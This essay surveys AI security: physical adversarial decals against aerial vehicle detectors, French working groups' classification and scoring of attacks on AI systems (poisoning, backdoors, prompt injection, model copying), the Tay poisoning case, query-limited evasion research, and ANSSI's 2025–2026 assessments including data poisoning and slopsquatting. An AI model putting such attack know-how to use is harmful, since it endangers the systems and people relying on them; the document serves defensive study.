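Most evidence for attacks on aerial image recognition comes from patterns that researchers paste into digital images. A real pattern has to be printed and then photographed through the open air before it reaches the model. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculated how much detail survives. Their decal is 2 metres wide, with 256 coloured cells across its width. If each pixel of the aerial image covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal spans only about 36 pixels, and each pixel blends roughly 7 × 7 cells into one colour. At twice the height, the same camera would capture the decal at only about 18 pixels across. Fine patterns disappear, so the attacker has to rely on coarse shapes.

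Viewing angle and light further degrade the pattern the camera sees. A camera looking at a flat roof from 60 degrees off the vertical sees it at half its length, and sun or shade changes how the printed colours look. Rain and fog can also hide the pattern, as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes for painted vehicles.

Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect on the models when they tested printed decals, but the test was too small to show that the attack fails outdoors. The attack had succeeded at a rate of 0.121 in simulation, and the physical test showed only that the real rate was probably no higher than 0.133. An experiment with no success in 21 independent attempts would give the same upper limit at 95% confidence. The simulations are more damaging for the attacker, because most of the apparent success against detectors came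 from the mere presence of an object. The team measured this by comparing each decal with a control of the same size, since any object on a roof can disturb a detector. For the two main decals, the pattern itself added no more than 0.026 to the success rate on any of the four detectors.

Woo and Lee (2026) had more success in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, which used printed patterns to hide real vehicles from YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. In digital images, strips laid around the vehicle worked best and cut the detector's confidence score by 85.51% on average. Outdoors, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better than the strips, with a score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343. If that ratio is the score with the patch divided by the score without it, as the name suggests, confidence fell by roughly 66% to 80%. Simulating weather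 while designing the patterns did not necessarily improve them.

Even "physical" tests can be quite different from battlefield conditions. *R-PGA* (2026) describes a test that used a 1:24 scale model of an Audi as the vehicle. At that scale, a camera about 4 metres away simulates a view from 100 metres, but with almost none of the haze.

Woo and Lee also gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters. An army would rarely start with that knowledge. It could capture a drone and query its model repeatedly, as in Aubert's scenario for copying a model, but a pattern designed against the captured model might not work on a version the enemy has since retrained.

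## The French working groups and the case for a separate field of AI security

Very little is public about Berthier's group at Hub France IA beyond his title as its head. No founding date, member list or publication by the group has been found, nor has any text in which Berthier calls for AI security to be a separate field.

Hub France IA published on AI and cybersecurity in those years through other groups. Its generative AI group wrote *Risques de l'IA Générative* (2024), on cybersecurity as a use case. Two groups launched by Campus Cyber produced the work on attacks against AI systems.

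### The two groups at Campus Cyber

The first group ran from May 2021 to December 2023, according to Campus Cyber's *AI and cybersecurity*. Four of its five initial objectives concerned AI as a tool for defenders: a catalogue of uses, an environment for experiments, training courses and a map of start-ups. The fifth was to identify threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them.

For that objective, the members applied EBIOS Risk Manager, ANSSI's standard method for analysing cyber risks, to an AI system. They found five patterns of attack: poisoning the training data, attacks on the supply of data, attacks on the supply of software libraries, oracle attacks on the model in service, and evasion attacks on it. A corrupted library would threaten any program, while the other four depend on the system's data or its model. The group also proposed two new posts: a security contact who works among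 a company's data scientists, and a "facilitator", a security correspondent with practical knowledge of both subjects. Campus Cyber does not list the members, so it is unclear whether Berthier, who was leading his own group in 2021, took part.

The consulting firm HeadMind Partners and Hub France IA jointly lead the second group, AI Security. Half of the group, led by HeadMind Partners and the bank BNP Paribas, reviews ANSSI's April 2024 guide to securing generative AI. Its members look for passages that confuse experts who don't know AI, and for requirements that ANSSI should add. The other half studies attacks and defences. Its leaders are General Patrick Perrot, whose views on autonomous robots appear above, and Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, scientific adviser at Hub France IA.

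This second half wrote the white paper *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA*, whose third version came out in February 2026. In September 2026 Hub France IA still offered version 3 and announced a fourth for the autumn, which is to include a method for working out what an attack would cost an organisation and how much risk remains after it takes precautions.

Berthier is not among the four coordinators, 19 contributors and eight reviewers credited in version 3 of the white paper. He is also not credited in Hub France IA's 2025 version, which lists the same four coordinators, along with 14 contributors and six reviewers. The white paper therefore can't count as evidence of his views, although it comes partly from the association where he led a group.

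### How the white paper sorts and rates attacks

The group sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, then by family, then individually. It took its seven stages from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes principles for AI. The group found ANSSI's three phases (training, deployment and production) too coarse, and they omit the end of a system's life. The table counts the attacks listed in the contents of version 3.

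| Stage | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 1 | Manipulated design requirements |
| Data collection and processing | 4 | Corrupted labels, backdoors, theft of stored data |
| Building or adapting a model | 3 | Altered parameters, malicious code |
| Testing | 2 | Poisoned test data, manipulated metrics |
| Deployment | 3 | Substitution of another model |
| Operation and maintenance | 19 | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, copying a model |
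| Retirement | 2 | Data left behind, reuse of the model |

More than half of the 34 attacks fall in the stage when outsiders can usually reach the system. The boundaries between stages are debatable, though, and the group has reclassified some attacks. In 2025 it put adversarial examples under testing and listed backdoors twice, where the attacker plants them and where the attacker triggers them. Version 3 puts adversarial examples under operation and lists only the planting of backdoors, under data collection. A team that runs a finished model and consults only the sheets for its own stage will therefore find no sheet on backdoors, even though it would suffer the attack.

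Each attack receives two ratings from 1 to 3, which are rounded averages:

Impact = (availability + integrity + confidentiality + reliability) / 4

Technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5

Availability concerns whether people can still use the system. Integrity covers damage to the data or the model and how hard that damage is to trace and repair, and reliability covers whether the system still does its job. For technical ease, a high score means an easy attack. A 3 for time means the attack takes a day at most, and a 3 for access means any member of the public can try it. An average of 1.5 or more rounds up to 2, and one of 2.5 or more rounds up to 3. If a criterion does not apply, the group leaves it out and averages the rest.

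That last rule can change a rating. Copying a model by querying it harms only confidentiality, so Hub France IA marks the other three criteria "not applicable" and the impact is 3 / 1 = 3, or high. But the group defines a score of 1 as little or no apparent effect, which fits those three criteria just as well. Scoring them 1 would make the impact (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, or medium.

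### The chatbot Tay in the scheme

The group demonstrates its method on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned continuously from its conversations, so when malicious users bombarded it with racist and offensive messages, it began to post similar ones. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours.

Hub France IA classes this as poisoning. The users acted while Tay was in service, but their messages did harm because they became training data. The group describes the attack in terms from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. The users used their access to the chat platform to compromise the training data, and the poisoning persisted in the model, which lost its integrity.

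The table compares Tay's scores with those for two other attacks in version 3.

| | Tay | Corrupted training data | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | n/a | n/a | 2 |
| Integrity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confidentiality | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Reliability | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average impact | 2.5 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Published impact | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average ease | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Published ease | 3 | 2 | 2 |

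Tay's average impact of 2.5 should round to 3 under the group's own rule, but the published rating is 2. Perhaps someone counted the two missing criteria as 1, which would give (1 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.75 and round to 2. Tay's access score of 2 is also odd, because it means that the attacker must be an authenticated internal user, when anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay. In a separate worked example, the group gives a public chatbot of this kind the maximum score on all five ease criteria. Correcting Tay's access score raises its average ease from 2.6 to 2.8 and leaves the ease rating at 3.

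The group calls its scores generic and subjective and asks readers to adapt them to their own organisation. The scores help AI and security staff discuss the same attack criterion by criterion, but they are too fragile for ranking attacks. In the published scores, Tay looks less serious than a backdoor only because of rounding.

Version 3 also rates the remedies. Restoring a saved, stable version of the model is simple and highly effective, while rebuilding the model from reliable data is difficult and only partly effective. Restoring a saved version works only if somebody knows when the tampering began. With Tay this was obvious within hours, but an attacker who shifts a detector's threshold a little at a time may have affected every saved version before anyone notices. ANSSI's 2024 guide is stricter and rules out ever retraining a model in production. That rule would have protected Tay,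 but it would also have prevented the continuous learning that Microsoft had built into it.

### Furon's argument and the case for a separate field

The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay supports both sides of the argument over whether AI security should be a separate field. Users exploited the fact that Tay learned from what they said to it, but the best remedy was a backup, a standard tool of system administration. According to the white paper, an attacker must penetrate an AI system before attacking it. Tay's users attacked it through a public chat window, so it is a counterexample unless using that window counts as penetration.

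The clearest French argument for studying AI security in its own right comes from Teddy Furon, who proposed the SAIDA chair and is a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. In *SAIDA*, a set of slides about the chair, he gives his motto as "Security of M.L. before M.L. for security", where M.L. stands for machine learning. He argues that people should study a tool's own weaknesses before they use it to protect something else. He adds that he has seen this history before, first with digital watermarking, which hides an identifying mark in a file, and then with software that searches for images by their content. The slides give no details of either case to support the comparison.

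The chair's research is better evidence because it deals with questions that ordinary security specialists seldom face, such as how to show that no small change to an input will alter a neural network's answer. A formal proof would show this, but proofs can become impractically slow as networks get larger. Furon's team instead estimates the probability that a random nearby input changes the answer and certifies the network if that probability is below an extremely small threshold.

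The team tested its method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks replace a two-gigabyte table of decisions, and compared the results with those of a formal verifier on 225 cases. The two agreed on 210. The new method decided six cases that the verifier could not settle and certified nine that the verifier had rejected. Those nine matter for security because, as with the spam filter, an attacker can search for a dangerous input that random tests would almost never find.

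A second project studied attackers who see only a model's final label. Furon says the best existing attacks need about 5,000 queries per image. With only 500 queries, his team's method succeeded on 90% of images under the loosest of three limits on how much it could alter them, compared with 79% for the best rival method. Under the strictest limit, the figures were 23% and 17%. Operators who rely on limiting queries need results like these to decide how many to allow.

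The French armed forces ministry (Ministère des Armées) also treats the model as something to protect in itself. Its *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* describes a tool that the ministry singled out for protecting systems such as image classifiers. The tool has two parts, neither of which would stop a thief from using a stolen password. PyRAT proves mathematically that imperceptible changes of a given kind cannot fool a network. PARTICUL finds recurring features in a dataset and gives new data a confidence score, which helps to catch visible additions such as patches.

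Furon wants learned detectors to be studied before they are used, but does not demand perfect security first. A defender could object that attackers won't wait for the research, and that a detector with known weaknesses may still catch intrusions that a database of old threats would miss. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), which 19 foreign partners co-signed, says AI tools already strengthen cyberdefence. The two positions conflict only when someone relies on a detector that nobody has tested against an informed attacker.

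### ANSSI's case for treating AI as software

ANSSI defines cybersecurity the same way for an AI system as for any other system. It is the study of weaknesses, and of measures against them, that keeps the system confidential, intact and available in the face of an attacker. Weaknesses can lie in individual components, in the architecture or in the connections to a wider network. The agency accepts that a learned model has weaknesses of its own, but it fits them into this definition by counting training as part of the supply chain, so that poisoned training data resemble a faulty part from a supplier.

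The definition excludes wrong answers that no attacker caused, which ANSSI assigns to safety, unless the error gives an attacker an opening. In one of ANSSI's examples, a model that writes rules for a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside, makes them too lax, and an intruder gets through. The white paper draws the line differently. Its reliability score covers how far an attack degrades a system's answers, and ANSSI has no separate property for this.

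Its second argument is that classic attacks, such as those using hijacked accounts or flaws in software components, are the most credible ones against AI systems. ANSSI made this judgement in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a press release of 12 February 2025, which described AI systems as still fundamentally software. As an example of poisoning, the agency imagined an attacker who teaches a warehouse's video surveillance to ignore anyone dressed in a certain colour, but said this would be particularly complex and need a great deal of preparation.

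Supporters of a separate field can accept all of this and still argue that the likelihood of an attack is a poor guide to the expertise needed to stop it, and ANSSI's own texts help their case. In the same press release, ANSSI acknowledged that security teams must cover a system's whole life and all its suppliers to deal properly with attacks specific to AI. It also warned that the root cause of a model's unexpected behaviour is particularly hard to find. After a suspected attack, investigators may not know for a long time whether the model can be trusted again, so the organisation must be able to work without it. With its partners, ANSSI asked governments to support research on adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks specific to AI and the defences against them. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* adds that the agency wants both to apply existing cyber rules and to develop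 new ones suited to AI.

The agency can answer that these are extensions of cybersecurity, and that a separate field would divide people who need each other's expertise. The day before the press release, it ran a crisis exercise with Campus Cyber in which about 250 experts in AI and in cybersecurity had to handle an attack on an AI system and its supply chain. The agency's director, Vincent Strubel, concluded that the two groups must learn to work together better.

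AI security is already a separate field in research, because estimating how a neural network behaves near a given input takes mathematics that a network administrator has no reason to know. But a separate AI security team inside a company or an army would be a mistake, because the split would make it harder for the team to notice a stolen account and for its colleagues to notice a poisoned dataset. The first Campus Cyber group's proposal, a security specialist who works among the data scientists, is better than having either a separate team or no specialist.

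### The 2026 assessment

ANSSI's February 2026 assessment, published by its emergency team CERT-FR, covers only generative AI and largely keeps to the earlier position. The kinds of attackers likely to target AI systems seem similar to those who attack conventional ones, and nobody had reported a poisoning incident to the agency.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that poisoning doesn't happen, because a backdoor can stay hidden until someone triggers it. Poisoning has happened elsewhere, too. Besides Tay, Hub France IA lists a case involving VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware.

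CERT-FR also cites the 250-document experiment on language models, and reports that this number would stay the same whatever the amount of training data. That claim goes further than the experiment did, but the result still suggests that poisoning does not always take great effort. It applies best to models trained on public web pages, since anyone can publish one. The warehouse in ANSSI's example is a harder target, because an attacker would first have to gain access to the surveillance system's training data.

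In the same assessment, ANSSI also judged most generative models too unstable and too limited to find unknown software flaws quickly and in large numbers. Anthropic's Mythos made that judgement outdated before the end of the year.

The incidents that CERT-FR does report mostly support the agency's emphasis on classic attacks. In 2022 and 2023, criminals used password-stealing malware to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they then resold. A newer technique, "slopsquatting", is harder to classify. Language models that help programmers sometimes invent the names of software packages. Attackers collect these names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for someone to install one. The packages are ordinary malware and the attackers never touch the model, but the attack works only because the model makes these mistakes.
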